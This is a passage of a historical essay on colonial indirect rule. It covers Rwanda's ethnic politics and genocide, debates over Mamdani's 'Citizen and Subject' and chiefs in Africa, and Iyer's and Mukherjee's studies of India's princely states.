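Belgium sent Colonel Guy Logiest to restore order. In the following months he replaced more than half of the Tutsi chiefs and subchiefs with Hutu, reversing Belgium's policy of thirty years earlier, when it had removed Hutu chiefs. In the local elections of 1960, Kayibanda's party, Parmehutu, won 2,390 of 3,125 council seats. Only 19 of the 229 new mayors were Tutsi. In January 1961 the mayors and councillors proclaimed a republic, and in September voters rejected the monarchy by about four to one.

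Hutu leaders had won a real majority, but with Belgian support and during expulsions. About 120,000 people, most of them Tutsi, had fled to neighboring countries by independence in 1962. When armed exiles attacked from Burundi in December 1963, officials and local militias killed some 10,000 Tutsi who had stayed in Rwanda. The victims were mostly farmers, and almost none had ever been a chief or subchief, since there were about 600 such posts and roughly 400,000 Tutsi.

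### From the revolution to the genocide

In 1990 children of the exiles invaded Rwanda from Uganda as the Rwandan Patriotic Front. On April 6, 1994, during a fragile peace, somebody shot down the plane of President Juvénal Habyarimana. Over the next hundred days the army, militias and ordinary civilians killed between 500,000 and one million people, most of them Tutsi, including about three-quarters of the Tutsi recorded in the 1991 census. At roadblocks the killers checked identity cards, which carried ethnic labels because the republic had chosen to keep them. According to *Papers to Ward Off the Threat*, the republic used the labels to control the Tutsi, and its officials worried constantly that Tutsi were forging Hutu papers.

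Newbury (1995), in *Background To Genocide*, rejected the idea of ancient tribal hatred that was common in the American press and called the killing planned and calculated. The record before 1959 supports this view, since nobody has found an earlier mass killing of Tutsi for being Tutsi. That record is also a problem for any explanation that rests mainly on Vansina's research. The court's demands in the late nineteenth century can explain resentment and why the labels already mattered when Europeans arrived, but not the racial theory, the booklets or the reversal of 1959.

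Newbury's account of colonial oppression explains the revolution best. It shows why the revolt took an ethnic form and why people in regions with little shared history joined it. It is much less useful for explaining the 1994 genocide, which happened six years after her book came out. By then the Tutsi chiefs had been gone for more than thirty years, and most victims were no richer than their killers.

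In *When Victims Become Killers*, Mahmood Mamdani argues that colonial rule in Rwanda differed from indirect rule elsewhere, which divided Africans into ethnic groups that all counted as native. The Belgians classed the Hutu as natives and the Tutsi as a race of foreign settlers. The revolution gave power to the Hutu but kept this distinction, so Hutu extremists in 1994 could see themselves as natives ridding their country of invaders. Their propaganda fits his argument closely. In a 1992 speech, the politician Léon Mugesera talked of sending the Tutsi back to Ethiopia by river.

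Leaders' statements are weaker evidence of why their followers killed. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed convicted killers in prison, and they spoke more often of fear, the war and pressure from other Hutu than of long-held hatred. Mamdani's theory also doesn't explain why the killing came in 1994 and not, for instance, in the 1970s, when the same labels and history were in place. To explain the timing, one has to consider the invasion, the threat of losing power and the president's death.

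Belgium governed Burundi together with Rwanda and used the same racial categories in both. In Burundi, a mainly Tutsi army kept power after independence, and in 1972 it massacred Hutu on an enormous scale. Belgian rule left both countries dangerously divided, but what happened around independence and afterward determined which group killed the other.

### Did the old kingdom teach people to obey?

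Heldring asked why many more ordinary people took part in the genocide in some places than in others. He compared 1,449 small administrative areas by how long the precolonial kingdom had ruled them. An extra century under the kingdom was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points in his measure of genocidal violence, which averaged 8 percent. The link was stronger for participation by civilians than by organizers of the killing.

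When the government was fighting rebels, by contrast, an extra century of royal rule went with 37 percent fewer violent events. The working paper reports this for the years both before and after the genocide, while the abstract of the journal version, Heldring (2021), mentions only the years before. Heldring argues that people in the older parts of the kingdom had learned to obey the state, both when it ordered killing and when it wanted peace.

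He tested this with 420 rural Rwandans who lived near an abandoned eighteenth-century border of the kingdom. Each played an anonymous game in which following a simple rule cost them money and nobody could catch them breaking it. People on the side that the kingdom had ruled about a century longer followed the rule more often. Birthplace predicted rule-following better than current residence did, which suggests that people had learned it growing up. Surveys showed a similar pattern, in that people in areas with a longer history of royal rule attended village meetings as often as people elsewhere but were less likely to speak.

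The older areas might have differed for another reason: they were closer to the court, where more Tutsi lived, so there were more potential victims. Heldring adjusted for the Tutsi share of the population, household income and distance to the present capital, and the result changed little. He also used distance from Nyanza to predict when the kingdom had reached each area, and got a similar result. Although the study covers 1,449 areas, the date of conquest varies only among 50 old districts, which weakens the evidence.

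The theory fits what happened in Butare, in the south, where the prefect opposed the genocide and large-scale killing began only after the government dismissed him. But it fits the 1959 revolt against the chiefs badly, because that revolt broke out in central Rwanda, not far from the old capital, where the habit of obeying chiefs should have been strong. Obedience also cannot explain why the government ordered a genocide, or why it chose the Tutsi as victims. And most people did not kill; Straus estimates that 14 to 17 percent of adult men took part.

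A study of the Kuba kingdom, in the Congo, used a similar game but found that people whose ancestors had lived under the kingdom were *less* likely to follow the rule. Heldring argues that the kingdom's laws and courts weakened people's own sense that they ought to follow rules. Rwanda's kings had no such formal institutions and relied on that sense of duty to get their demands met.

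## Mamdani's theory of decentralized despotism and its critics

In *Citizen and Subject*, the Ugandan scholar Mamdani (1996) asked why so many African governments had remained authoritarian after independence. He blamed the way colonial governments had ruled the countryside, through a "decentralized despotism" of chiefs that independent governments either kept or replaced with a despotism run from the capital. Other writers blamed African tribalism or Europe's failure to finish its civilizing mission. Mamdani's book on Rwanda, published five years later, treated Belgian rule there as an exception to the pattern he had described.

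### The argument of *Citizen and Subject*

In Mamdani's account, the colonial state had two halves. In the towns, civil law protected the rights of citizens, who were mostly Europeans. In the countryside, Native Authorities governed Africans as subjects under customary law. Africans who moved to town could escape their chief but gained few civil rights. Mamdani calls the urban half direct rule and the rural half indirect rule. He therefore uses the terms for two parts of one "bifurcated state" rather than for a French and a British method.

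A chief in the rural half held powers that civil law kept separate. If the government wanted farmers to terrace their hillsides against erosion, the chief could issue the order, send his police after a man who ignored it, judge the case and collect the fine. British colonies outlawed the use of force after the First World War, but the ban did not cover Native Authorities. Officials regarded compulsion as legitimate if it was customary, and they treated whatever a customary chief ordered as custom. As Mamdani puts it, "custom came to be the name of force." Richer peasants could often avoid the compulsion.

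Colonial governments also gave each officially recognized tribe its own law, authorities and land. Chiefs had once welcomed strangers because they wanted more followers. Once a person's right to land depended on belonging to the tribe, a neighbor from elsewhere became a possible rival. Tribal boundaries also divided the opposition, because people who rebelled against their chief were fighting members of their own group and had trouble joining forces with neighboring groups, who had different chiefs and customs.

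At independence, governments opened jobs, businesses and public office to Africans, but did much less to change how villages were governed. Where they kept the chiefs, the winner of a national election could control who became chief. Elections therefore decided "who will be master of all tribes" as well as who would represent the voters. More radical governments abolished the chiefs, as Guinea did, but gave party officials similar powers and used those powers to force development on peasants. Mamdani thought African states swung between these two systems because neither had made rural government democratic.

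Mamdani's remedy was to democratize the villages and the capital together. The most serious attempt he knew of was by Yoweri Museveni's National Resistance Army in Uganda. In the Luwero Triangle, their wartime base, the rebels gave rights to everyone who lived and worked in a place, whatever their ethnic origin. But once Museveni was in power, his movement treated demands for multiparty elections as a threat.

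### Apartheid as a form of indirect rule

Mamdani considered apartheid the basic form of the colonial state in Africa, while most earlier writers had treated it as unique to South Africa. The National Party built this system of racial separation after winning the country's 1948 election. Mamdani's main evidence is the Bantu Authorities Act of 1951, which created councils under chiefs and headmen in the reserves, the areas the government had set aside for Africans. The government claimed to be restoring "the natural native democracy." For the first time, the reserves had native treasuries and administrations paid from them, much like those Lugard's officials had set up in Northern Nigeria.

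The reserves then became "homelands." The Transkei received a territorial authority in 1956, self-government in 1963 and nominal independence in 1976. Ciskei, Venda and Bophuthatswana followed, while Zululand stopped short of independence.

Mamdani compares South Africa's homelands with neighboring Swaziland. In 1944 Britain's high commissioner could appoint and depose every chief there, including the paramount chief. A 1950 proclamation let the Swazi king issue 29 kinds of orders that customary courts would enforce, and another let him set up courts with the British commissioner's approval. Swaziland later gained real independence under its king. The homelands' independence changed little because South Africa's white minority kept control of the central state.

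This comparison works well for the homelands but less well for the cities. In *Democracy and the Colonial Heritage in Africa*, an article from about 1999, the historian Bill Freund argues that the most important part of apartheid took place in the urban townships. The government built them cheaply to house a stable Black workforce, and their residents were neither citizens nor a chief's subjects. Township school pupils led the resistance from the 1970s onward.

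Mamdani accounted for the cities in his definition of apartheid, which combined decentralized despotism in the reserves with centralized despotism in the towns. But that definition weakens his claim that apartheid was typical, because few other colonies had so many Africans living permanently in cities under such close control. Freund reasonably attributes this difference to South Africa's industrial economy.

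### From colonial chiefs to present-day governments

Freund also thinks Mamdani moves too quickly from colonial rule to the 1990s. Radical governments had ruled villages from the capital for years, and their interventions may have changed rural politics too much for anyone to isolate the effect of colonial chiefs.

The historian Frederick Cooper made a similar criticism in *Colonialism in Question* (2005), where he called this kind of argument "leapfrogging legacies." It links a cause in one period to a much later result and skips the years between. In those years, African trade unions and political parties won major concessions. France extended citizenship to its African subjects in 1946, and unions used this to demand equal pay and benefits. Cooper's *Decolonizing Decolonization* (2025) again recommended following the course of colonization and decolonization instead of searching for a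 colonial "legacy."

Mamdani credited mid-twentieth-century nationalists with linking town and countryside politically, and argued that they lost this link when they imposed reforms from above. This answers the charge that he ignored the period, but not the charge that he underestimated how much changed during it. Freund points to Rwanda, where the Hutu revolution removed the chiefs and created a refugee crisis with far worse consequences. Abolishing a colonial institution did not return the country to a point where it could simply become democratic.

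### Too little economics?

Freund would give more weight to money and markets. He notes that rural land rights almost everywhere mix market values with competing versions of custom, and that ambitious farmers exploit both. The disputes over cocoa land in the Gold Coast fit his description.

Marxist scholars had explained apartheid by employers' need for cheap labor. Mamdani wanted to build on their work, but argued that one cannot deduce how people are governed from how they make a living. He saw apartheid as an attempt to keep order in a country that was both colonial and partly industrial.

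Mamdani's position is sound, since similar economies can have very different local governments, but it explains only part of the compulsion. A chief's combined powers explain how he could make people in the Congo grow cotton, but his reasons for wanting cotton rather than something else depended on Belgian textile mills and the bonuses companies paid him.

In a 2023 collection about Mamdani's book, Steven Friedman argued that South Africa had removed race from its political system but that poverty still followed racial lines. In *Reading Mahmood Mamdani in a Decolonizing World*, Katumusiime (2024) replied on Mamdani's behalf that poverty and inequality also raise questions about the nature of the state.

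### Can town and countryside be separated?

Millions of people move between farm and city, and Freund doubts that the two were ever politically separate. In West Africa, many towns predated colonial rule, and their traders had long dealt with both European and African authorities. Léopold Senghor, who became Senegal's first president, grew much more powerful once he formed ties with the Muslim brotherhoods influential in the countryside.

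Mamdani had already addressed this criticism in his research on migrant workers in South Africa. Many lived in single-sex hostels in the cities but depended on customary rights at home. In the early 1990s Inkatha, a Zulu party based in the KwaZulu homeland, won many of them over by promising to defend those rights. The African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, had little presence in the hostels or the reserves. Violence spread between hostels and townships.

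The example shows that moving to a city does not necessarily free people from a chief. It is less persuasive as a general account of African politics, because not all migrants elsewhere depended on a chief for land. Freund thought that in South Africa unruly urban politicians would be a bigger threat to democracy than "rural patriarchs."

### One theory for a whole continent

In his *Review of Mahmood Mamdani (1996) Citizen and Subject*, the French Africanist Jean Copans objects to treating Africa as a single case and calls the historical unity of Black Africa "a colonial chimera." He also says that Mamdani chose his examples more or less at random, mostly from British colonies, and gave a very schematic picture of African societies before conquest. The book's chapters on resistance deal only with Uganda and South Africa.

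*Grasping the specificity of the political in Africa* (Africa Is a Country, 2015), a retrospective on Mamdani's book, defends treating Africa as a unit because scholars can then compare it with the rest of the world without ignoring what is specific to it. This is a good reason to ask a question about the whole continent, but it does not justify the choice of cases.

French rule shows why that choice matters, because the combined powers that Mamdani ascribes to the chief belonged mostly to the French commandant.

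### What Africans did with the system

Cooper and other historians also object that the words "citizen" and "subject" describe people's legal status better than their political lives. In *Citizenship, Belonging, and Political Community in Africa*, Hunter (2016) argues that there were always different kinds of subjects, who negotiated some of their rights locally. Cherry Leonardi's research in southern Sudan found that people could threaten to leave one chief for another, and that they went to colonial courts "to claim one's right." Aidan Russell found that people in Burundi just after independence acted as obedient subjects while making claims on the state as citizens.

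Mamdani agreed that custom was never only a tool of the powerful. Many of the peasant movements he studied wanted to limit chiefs' power by appealing to an older, more popular idea of custom. In a later essay, which Katumusiime quotes, he asked readers to see the book as "an unfolding dialectic between structure and agency."

People's room to bargain varied by place. They could credibly threaten to leave in southern Sudan, but the threat was weaker in Sierra Leone, where farmers who moved to another chiefdom lost land rights. Freund's own example of African influence, the legitimacy that Nigeria's warrant chiefs supposedly gained within a generation, is a poor one because thousands of women forced those chiefs to give up their caps of office in 1929.

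### How many chiefs ruled alone?

Mamdani wrote that the British had a single model of African authority, with a king over every state, a chief over every piece of land and a patriarch in every homestead. *African Political Institutions and the Impact of Colonialism* (Bolt, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) checked this against Hailey's surveys from the late 1940s. It classified the Native Authorities under 463 native treasuries in British Africa by whether the law recognized a chief alone, a chief with a council, or a council alone.

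| Territory | Treasuries | Chief alone | Chief and council | Council only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Nigeria | 59 | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| Nyasaland | 16 | 54% | 0% | 45% |
| Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) | 52 | 36% | 4% | 60% |
| Kenya | 26 | 12% | 0% | 88% |
| Eastern Nigeria | 95 | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| Gold Coast | 87 | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| Northern Rhodesia | 42 | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| Whole sample | 463 | 17% | 35% | 48% |

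Most chiefs who ruled alone were in places where rulers had faced few checks before conquest, such as the emirates of Northern Nigeria. Most council members held hereditary titles or were chosen by some form of popular selection, and chiefs and British officers seldom appointed them. Areas with a recognized council also spent a smaller share of their budgets on officials' salaries, which suggests that the councils had some influence. Bolt and colleagues conclude that the British usually kept existing checks on rulers, or combined small councils into larger ones, because creating despots provoked expensive revolts.

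Eastern Nigeria makes up a fifth of the sample, and its councils date from the reforms after the Women's War. But leaving the region out raises the share of chiefs who ruled alone only from 17 to about 21 percent.

A bigger problem is that a survey from about 1950 shows the system after decades of reform. In 1939, for example, the law still recognized each major Yoruba king in western Nigeria as the sole authority in his area, and officials added the councils in the late 1940s. One official account, however, maintained that the kings had always consulted their councils.

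The definition of a council also affects the result. In Kenya, a council controlled each district's treasury while appointed headmen governed the villages, and the study counts this as "council only." It does the same for Bukoba in Tanganyika, where eight chiefs sat together as a council. A Bukoba villager could therefore have lived under a powerful chief even though the study classifies the district as having only a council.

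These numbers refute the idea that Britain imposed one monarchical model everywhere. They are a weaker test of Mamdani's other claim, that the same authority made the rules, judged cases, collected taxes and punished people, because a council could also hold all of these powers. The statistics also exclude South Africa, Southern Rhodesia and Sierra Leone, which the study covers only in separate case descriptions.

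Bolt and colleagues agree that colonial rule contributed to dictatorship after independence, but they suggest it did so because colonial states were too large for the old local checks to restrain a national ruler.

### If chiefs were despots, why are they popular?

Carolyn Logan's *The Roots of Resilience* (2013) analyzed Afrobarometer surveys from 19 African countries and found broad support for traditional leaders. Most respondents wanted them to have more influence in local government. Logan attributed this support more to chiefs' perceived leadership qualities and their place in the community's identity than to any particular service they provided. An earlier study by Logan found that people who thought well of chiefs also tended to think well of elected councillors, and were no less committed to democracy.

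In *The Paradox of Traditional Chiefs in Democratic Africa* (2016), based mainly on research in Zambia, Kate Baldwin gives a practical reason for the support. A chief holds office for life and lives in the community, so he benefits from a new school or road for longer than a politician who may lose the next election. He can organize villagers' labor and tell a member of parliament what is needed. Voters who follow a chief's advice may therefore be choosing the candidate most likely to work well with him. On this view, the people of the Sierra Leonean chief who boasted that they went left when he said left may have had good reason to follow him.

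Evidence from Namibia is more favorable to Mamdani. In the 1890s, German officials responding to a cattle plague drew a veterinary boundary across the country. The boundary later separated the north, which colonial governments ruled through local leaders, from the south, which they ruled directly. *Indirect Colonial Rule Undermines Support for Democracy* (2018), by Marie Lechler and Lachlan McNamee, compares people near the old line and finds that those on the northern side were less likely to support democracy or to vote. The researchers suggest that living under influential traditional leaders had accustomed people to unelected authority.

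The comparison involves only one boundary, and the areas on either side differed in more than the role of chiefs. White settlers took much of the land in the south, while most of the fighting in Namibia's war of independence took place in the north. The result also concerns attitudes, so it does not show that northern chiefs governed badly.

Popular support for chiefs does not by itself refute Mamdani's theory, because he expected people to rally behind chiefs as long as they needed them to protect customary rights, "however residual these may be." A farmer whose only claim to land is through the chief has good reason to defend chieftaincy, even if he dislikes that chief. But if support and hostility both counted as confirmation, no survey of attitudes toward chiefs could disprove the theory.

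A fairer test is whether people who depend more on their chiefs also support them more. In Sierra Leone they did, since people expressed more respect for authority in chiefdoms where the ruling family had fewer rivals. Logan's results are harder to explain this way, because depending on a chief gives people no obvious reason to think better of their elected councillor too. The most informative evidence would show whether chiefs lost support after people gained land rights that no chief could revoke.

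Baldwin's research weakens the case for the word "despotism," since a chief whom nobody can dismiss may still bring a village a clinic. But he may also take a widow's field, and she would still have no way to remove him.

### The later books

Mamdani later extended the theory beyond Africa. *Define and Rule* (2012) traces indirect rule to the British reaction to the Indian uprising of 1857, when officials turned from changing Indian society to classifying and protecting what they took to be its customs. *Neither Settler nor Native* (2020) examines how modern states create permanent majorities and minorities, and treats American Indian reservations as an early model. *Slow Poison* (2025) returns to Uganda under Idi Amin and Museveni.

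Uganda had been the hopeful case in *Citizen and Subject*. Copans warned at the time that Museveni's success as a rebel should be judged separately from what he did with the state after 1986. Abdullah (2026) writes in *The Making of the Essential Mamdani* that the new book describes how a liberation movement can reproduce the political order it promised to overthrow.

Ibrahim Abdullah, a historian at the University of Sierra Leone, published a reassessment of *Citizen and Subject* in September 2026, thirty years after the book appeared. He thinks scholars now read the book as global theory and have forgotten the African debates behind it. Many of these took place at the University of Dar es Salaam from the late 1960s to the early 1980s, where Marxist scholars argued about class, law and the state. The anthropologist Archie Mafeje, for instance, had already argued that "tribe" was a product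 of colonial history.

Some of Mamdani's old colleagues in Dar es Salaam felt betrayed because the book gave up political economy. Mamdani answered that he had given up only its language. Abdullah largely accepts this, and argues that the change of language helped the book reach readers of postcolonial theory but hid where its questions came from. His essay shows that Freund's complaint about economics began among Mamdani's own allies, but as a history of ideas it does not settle whether the theory is right about chiefs.

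### South Africa's law on traditional leaders

Mamdani predicted in 1996 that South Africa's new democracy would leave the chiefs' power in the former reserves largely intact, because the ANC had no plan for reforming it and had allied itself with friendly chiefs. A 2003 law turned the tribal authorities created under the Bantu Authorities Act into "traditional councils," with places for women and some elected members.

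Parliament passed a broader law in 2019. SAnews' *National Assembly passes Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Bill* (2019) reported that it was meant to combine the existing legislation and, for the first time, legally recognise the communities and leaders of the Khoi-San, the country's earliest known inhabitants. Three years earlier, critics had told Parliament that the bill "retribalises the country," according to Polity's *Chiefs bill at odds with Constitution* (2016).

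Land-rights activists challenged the law, and in May 2023 the Constitutional Court declared it invalid because Parliament had not properly consulted the public. The court suspended its order to give Parliament time to replace the law. The suspension now lasts until May 29, 2027, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), so the 2019 law still applies. The government tabled a new bill on April 21, 2026 (Parliament of South Africa, 2026), and a committee asked for written comments in July. Parliament was still considering the bill in mid-November.

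The *Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Bill* (2026) would let the state recognize communities and leaders and withdraw that recognition. A leader's official position would therefore still depend on the state, as it did under the 1951 act.

But rural South Africans are no longer subjects in Mamdani's full sense. During the constitutional talks of 1993, traditional leaders tried to exempt customary law from the Bill of Rights, according to GroundUp's *Which law recognises tribal authorities and governs them*. They failed, so people can challenge a chief or a custom in court. The 2023 ruling shows that they can also challenge the laws that give chiefs their powers. But such cases take money and years, and daily practice has changed more slowly than the law. On November 24, 2026, four public watchdog bodies opened a conference on women traditional leaders, who still face systemic discrimination,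 according to SAnews' *Four Chapter 9 institutions convene conference on women traditional leaders* (2026).

Some traditional leaders also use the history of colonial rule to argue for a stronger royal hierarchy. Mathole Motshekga, a senior figure in the Bolobedu kingdom, says colonial influence led South African law to group monarchs with ordinary chiefs. He wants the constitution to separate them. In the African system he describes, monarchs appoint chiefs and chiefs appoint village heads. Villagers who lose a case can appeal to the chief's court and then to the monarch's, but they do not choose any of these leaders.

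## India: the princely states

Britain had governed through Indian princes for more than a century before Lugard adapted the method, along with the title of Resident, to Northern Nigeria. In 1910 the British government recognized about 680 princely states, according to *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer 2010). They covered about 45 percent of the Indian empire (excluding Burma and Sind) and had 23 percent of its people. Some consisted of a few villages, while Hyderabad was larger than Great Britain. Britain ruled the rest, known as British India, directly.

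### Treaties, garrisons and Residents

The East India Company, which ran Britain's Indian territories until 1858, bound many of the more important rulers through "subsidiary alliances." The Company promised to defend each ruler and stationed troops in his territory. In return, he paid for the troops, in cash or by giving up land, and let the Company control his foreign relations. A British Resident lived at his court to advise him and report on him. Hyderabad made such an alliance in 1798.

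A ruler who fell behind on his payments could lose territory. Iyer counted 269 present-day districts that came under direct British rule. The British conquered 176 of them, and Indian rulers ceded or granted another 61, usually because they owed debts or tribute. In 1853 Hyderabad gave up the province of Berar because it owed money for troops under British officers.

At first the Company used friendly states as a "ring fence" against the stronger Maratha and Sikh powers. After it won battles in central India in 1817–18, it made all the states subordinate. Princes could no longer go to war, deal with other states or employ Europeans without the Company's permission. Many treaties also limited the size of their armies. Most states paid an annual tribute, which took up to 28 percent of revenue in the states Iyer studied.

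A few treaties also covered internal affairs. The ruler of Panna had to ban *sati*, the burning of widows, and the ruler of Oudh had to promise policies that would make his subjects prosperous. The promise was vague enough that the Company could easily accuse him of breaking it. In 1856 the Company annexed Oudh for "misrule."

### The doctrine of lapse

Indian rulers without sons often adopted an heir, and the British had usually accepted this. Between 1836 and 1847, fifteen rulers died without a natural heir, and the Company annexed only one of their states. But Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, held that such a state should "lapse" to the Company unless there was a strong political reason to spare it.

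Eight rulers died without a natural heir during Dalhousie's term. He annexed Satara, Sambalpur, Jhansi, Nagpur and Ajaigarh, although his successor, Lord Canning, returned Ajaigarh to an adopted heir. The Company's directors in London stopped him from annexing Karauli. An earlier agreement allowed the queen of Orchha to adopt an heir, and a nephew succeeded in Chhatarpur.

In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army mutinied, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. Historians disagree about whether it was a planned war of independence, a defense of religion and custom, or a mutiny over pay and promotion. The doctrine of lapse gave some ruling families a reason to join, though it cannot explain the soldiers' part in the revolt. Dalhousie had refused to recognize the adopted son of the late ruler of Jhansi. The ruler's widow, Rani Lakshmibai, died fighting the British in 1858.

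Many other princes sent troops to help the British or protected Europeans in their territory. After the British suppressed the revolt, the Crown took over from the Company, and Queen Victoria proclaimed that "we desire no extension of our present territorial possessions." Canning sent the princes documents guaranteeing that Britain would recognize adopted heirs. After that, only one more district in Iyer's count came under direct rule, through an exchange of territory with Gwalior.

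### What a prince could decide

Princes made laws, collected taxes and ran their own courts and police, and some issued their own money. Their powers depended on their state's rank. "First-class" states could sentence their own subjects to death, though not British subjects, while "third-class" states could try only small civil cases. Some princes adopted British India's legal codes and currency, usually without being forced to.

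The British reserved the right to intervene if bad government threatened to cause disorder. They might appoint an administrator or a council of regency for a time, or depose the prince and install a relative. Between 1858 and 1947 they deposed a ruler in 21 of the 71 states in Iyer's main sample. Some viceroys, as governors-general were called after 1858, intervened more than others. During Lord Curzon's term, from 1899 to 1905, fifteen rulers had to abdicate or temporarily lost their powers.

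A prince's subjects had no legal way to remove him, but they could protest on a scale that alarmed the British, who then decided whether he had misruled. Protest gave subjects some influence, though only over abuses the British also found dangerous.

### Using rulers' deaths to compare the two systems

Iyer, an economist, studied whether direct or indirect rule left Indians better off. Simply comparing British India with the princely states would be misleading because the British had taken better farmland. British districts got about 1,500 millimeters of rain a year, compared with about 1,080 in princely ones. The former British districts had higher crop yields after independence, but the extra rain could have been the reason.

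Dalhousie's policy let Iyer avoid this selection problem, because whether a ruler died without a natural heir between 1848 and 1856 probably had little to do with the quality of his land. Iyer took the states still under their own rulers in 1848 and compared those where such a death occurred with the rest.

A district's chance of coming under British rule rose by about 67 percentage points if its ruler died without an heir. Not every such death led to annexation, and the British took Punjab, Oudh and Berar for other reasons. In districts whose ruler had died without an heir, the share of villages with a middle school was later 6.1 percentage points lower. If annexation caused this whole difference, it lowered the share by about 9 points (6.1 divided by 0.67).

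By this method, British rule had no clear effect on farming. But in 1981 and 1991, directly ruled districts had middle schools in 37 percent fewer villages, health subcenters in 70 percent fewer, and good roads in 46 percent fewer. In the early 1990s, their infant mortality was about a third higher and their poverty rate nearly 40 percent higher.

Iyer also looked at states whose rulers died without natural heirs between 1858 and 1884, when the British no longer annexed states for this reason. If such deaths did harm in some other way, such as through succession fights, these states should also have had fewer public services. They did have significantly fewer primary schools, but they did not have fewer of most other services.

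The method's main weakness is that only eight states had a ruler die in this way under Dalhousie, and only four of them stayed under British rule. A test designed for such small numbers still supports an overall gap in public services, but the gap in middle schools alone could be due to chance. The gaps also shrink considerably when Iyer compares districts within the same modern Indian state. Her study is therefore better evidence that direct rule left fewer services than it is of the size of the gap.

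### Why might princes have provided more?

Some of the difference existed before independence. In 1911 only about 5 percent of Indians could read and write, and Iyer estimates that literacy was 3 percentage points lower under direct rule. In the 1890s princely states also collected more tax, 3.42 rupees a person compared with 2.47 in British India. But adjusting for taxes barely changed the gap in services.

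Iyer favours the explanation that princes had better incentives than British officials. Each state had on average four or five rulers between 1858 and 1947, so a prince could expect to still be in power when a new school or road began to bring benefits. In 1936 two-thirds of British India's district officers had held their posts for less than a year. A prince could also lose his throne for governing badly, whereas a British officer was more likely to be transferred.

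Iyer shows that princely states later had more public services than directly ruled districts only where the British had not deposed a ruler. This suggests that good government had lasting benefits, but it does not show that the threat of removal produced good government, because every prince faced that threat.

In some provinces of British India, by contrast, the British made landlords, called *zamindars*, responsible for collecting the land tax. These landlords could lose their rights for failing to pay the government but not for treating villagers badly. Iyer found that the difference between direct and indirect rule was mainly in areas with landlords, with no significant difference where cultivators paid the government directly.

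The grounds for dismissing an intermediary may therefore matter as much as who could dismiss him. Princes, landlords and Congolese chiefs all answered to higher authorities. But a prince risked his position if he provoked unrest, while a landlord or chief risked his if he failed to deliver what the government demanded.

### Did the gap close?

*The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir 2024) extended the comparison to the 2001 and 2011 censuses. The table shows the estimated effect of direct rule on the share of villages with each service. A minus sign means that the share was lower in directly ruled districts.

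| Service | 1961 | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school | −12.7 | 0.0 | +3.3 | +5.4 |
| Middle school | −6.8 | −8.8 | −8.0 | −0.6 |
| High school | −3.7 | −6.8 | −4.2 | −8.1 |
| Primary health center | no estimate | −3.9 | −0.7 | −3.2 |
| Health subcenter | no estimate | −6.3 | −5.0 | −2.9 |
| Road | −7.7 | −20.4 | −10.4 | +0.6 |

*Difference in percentage points*

None of the differences in 2001 or 2011 is statistically significant. In *The long shadow of British rule*, a podcast about the research, Phillips and Iyer (2026) say that the gaps had closed completely by 2011. They credit government programs that directed schools, clinics and roads to places without them.

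That conclusion is too strong for some services. The high school estimate was slightly larger in 2011 than in 1991, although it was not statistically significant in either year. The estimate for primary health centers was nearly as large in 2011 as in 1991, and lost statistical significance mainly because it was less precise. The evidence is much better for primary schools, where the gap had disappeared by 1981, and for roads, where the 2011 estimate rules out a gap as large as the one in 1991. The road figures also show that gaps did not shrink steadily after independence, although the 1961 data omit several states.

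Iyer and Weir note that other studies comparing the two systems have found mixed results. One used satellite images of lights at night and found faster economic growth in the former princely states. Others found more private investment, more cooperation and less inequality between castes in areas formerly under direct rule.

### Princely rule and the Maoist insurgency

The political scientist Shivaji Mukherjee sees a more harmful legacy of indirect rule. He studied India's Maoist insurgency, also called the Naxalite movement after Naxalbari, the West Bengal village where it began in 1967. Most of its supporters came from low castes and indigenous tribal groups. At its height it operated in roughly 40 percent of India's districts.

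In *Colonial Origins of Maoist Insurgency in India*, Mukherjee (2013) counts government by landlords as an informal kind of indirect rule, alongside formal rule by princes. He argues that both left behind weak local government and a resentful population from which the Maoists could recruit. The rebels grew strong in landlord areas such as Bihar in the north, and in the south in former princely states such as Bastar and in Telangana, the eastern part of Hyderabad state.

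He tested this with a 2005 list of 55 districts that the Home Ministry considered Maoist-affected. Landlord areas were more likely to be on the list. Former princely districts were clearly more likely to be on it only when he compared them with other districts in the same modern state. This comparison is reasonable because Indian states differ in politics and policing, but the princely states as a whole did not stand out.

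Mukherjee also considered whether the British had left princes in charge of places that were already hard to govern. One of his tests uses Canning's promise to recognize adopted heirs. In the 1860s another governor-general, John Lawrence, applied this policy in central India and turned some landlords' estates into princely states, though the region had taken no part in the revolt. Another uses the timing of European wars, when the British had less money for conquest and were more willing to sign treaties. Both tests supported a link between princely rule and later insurgency.

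Mukherjee (2018), in *Historical legacies of colonial indirect rule*, looks more closely at the central Indian state of Chhattisgarh. He argues that its princely states became pockets of weak government and poverty, where tribal people resented outsiders' exploitation of their forests and minerals.

Verghese and Teitelbaum (2019), in *Conquest and Conflict*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They studied violence in 589 districts from 1980 to 2011 and found that districts with more British influence tended to have stronger insurgencies. They blame the British for increasing land inequality, ranking castes and tribes, and filling the bureaucracy with upper-caste officials.

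Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Mukherjee, Verghese and Teitelbaum all blame landlords, but Mukherjee treats landlords as a form of indirect rule, while Verghese and Teitelbaum treat the power the British gave them as an effect of British influence. It seems odd to call Bengal indirectly ruled, since it was the Company's first major territory and British officials administered it. The studies also differ in whether they measure rebel control or violence. Rebels who firmly control an area may have little need for violence there.

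The studies disagree mainly about the princely states, and each has a weakness there. Mukherjee's list dates from more than twenty years after the insurgency took hold in central India, so it partly reflects later fighting and policing. Verghese and Teitelbaum measure British interference in a princely state by the number of guns the British fired to salute its ruler, but the salute reflected the state's importance, which is not the same as how often the British intervened.

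Mukherjee's results do not contradict Iyer's finding on schools and roads, because princely states could have had more schools on average and still included some very badly governed districts. He also found errors in Iyer's data. For example, she had classified two districts, Bastar and Rajnandgaon, as British although princes had ruled them. Two districts would hardly affect a comparison of the whole country, but they could matter more in the smaller sample behind her main results.

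### Baroda and Hyderabad

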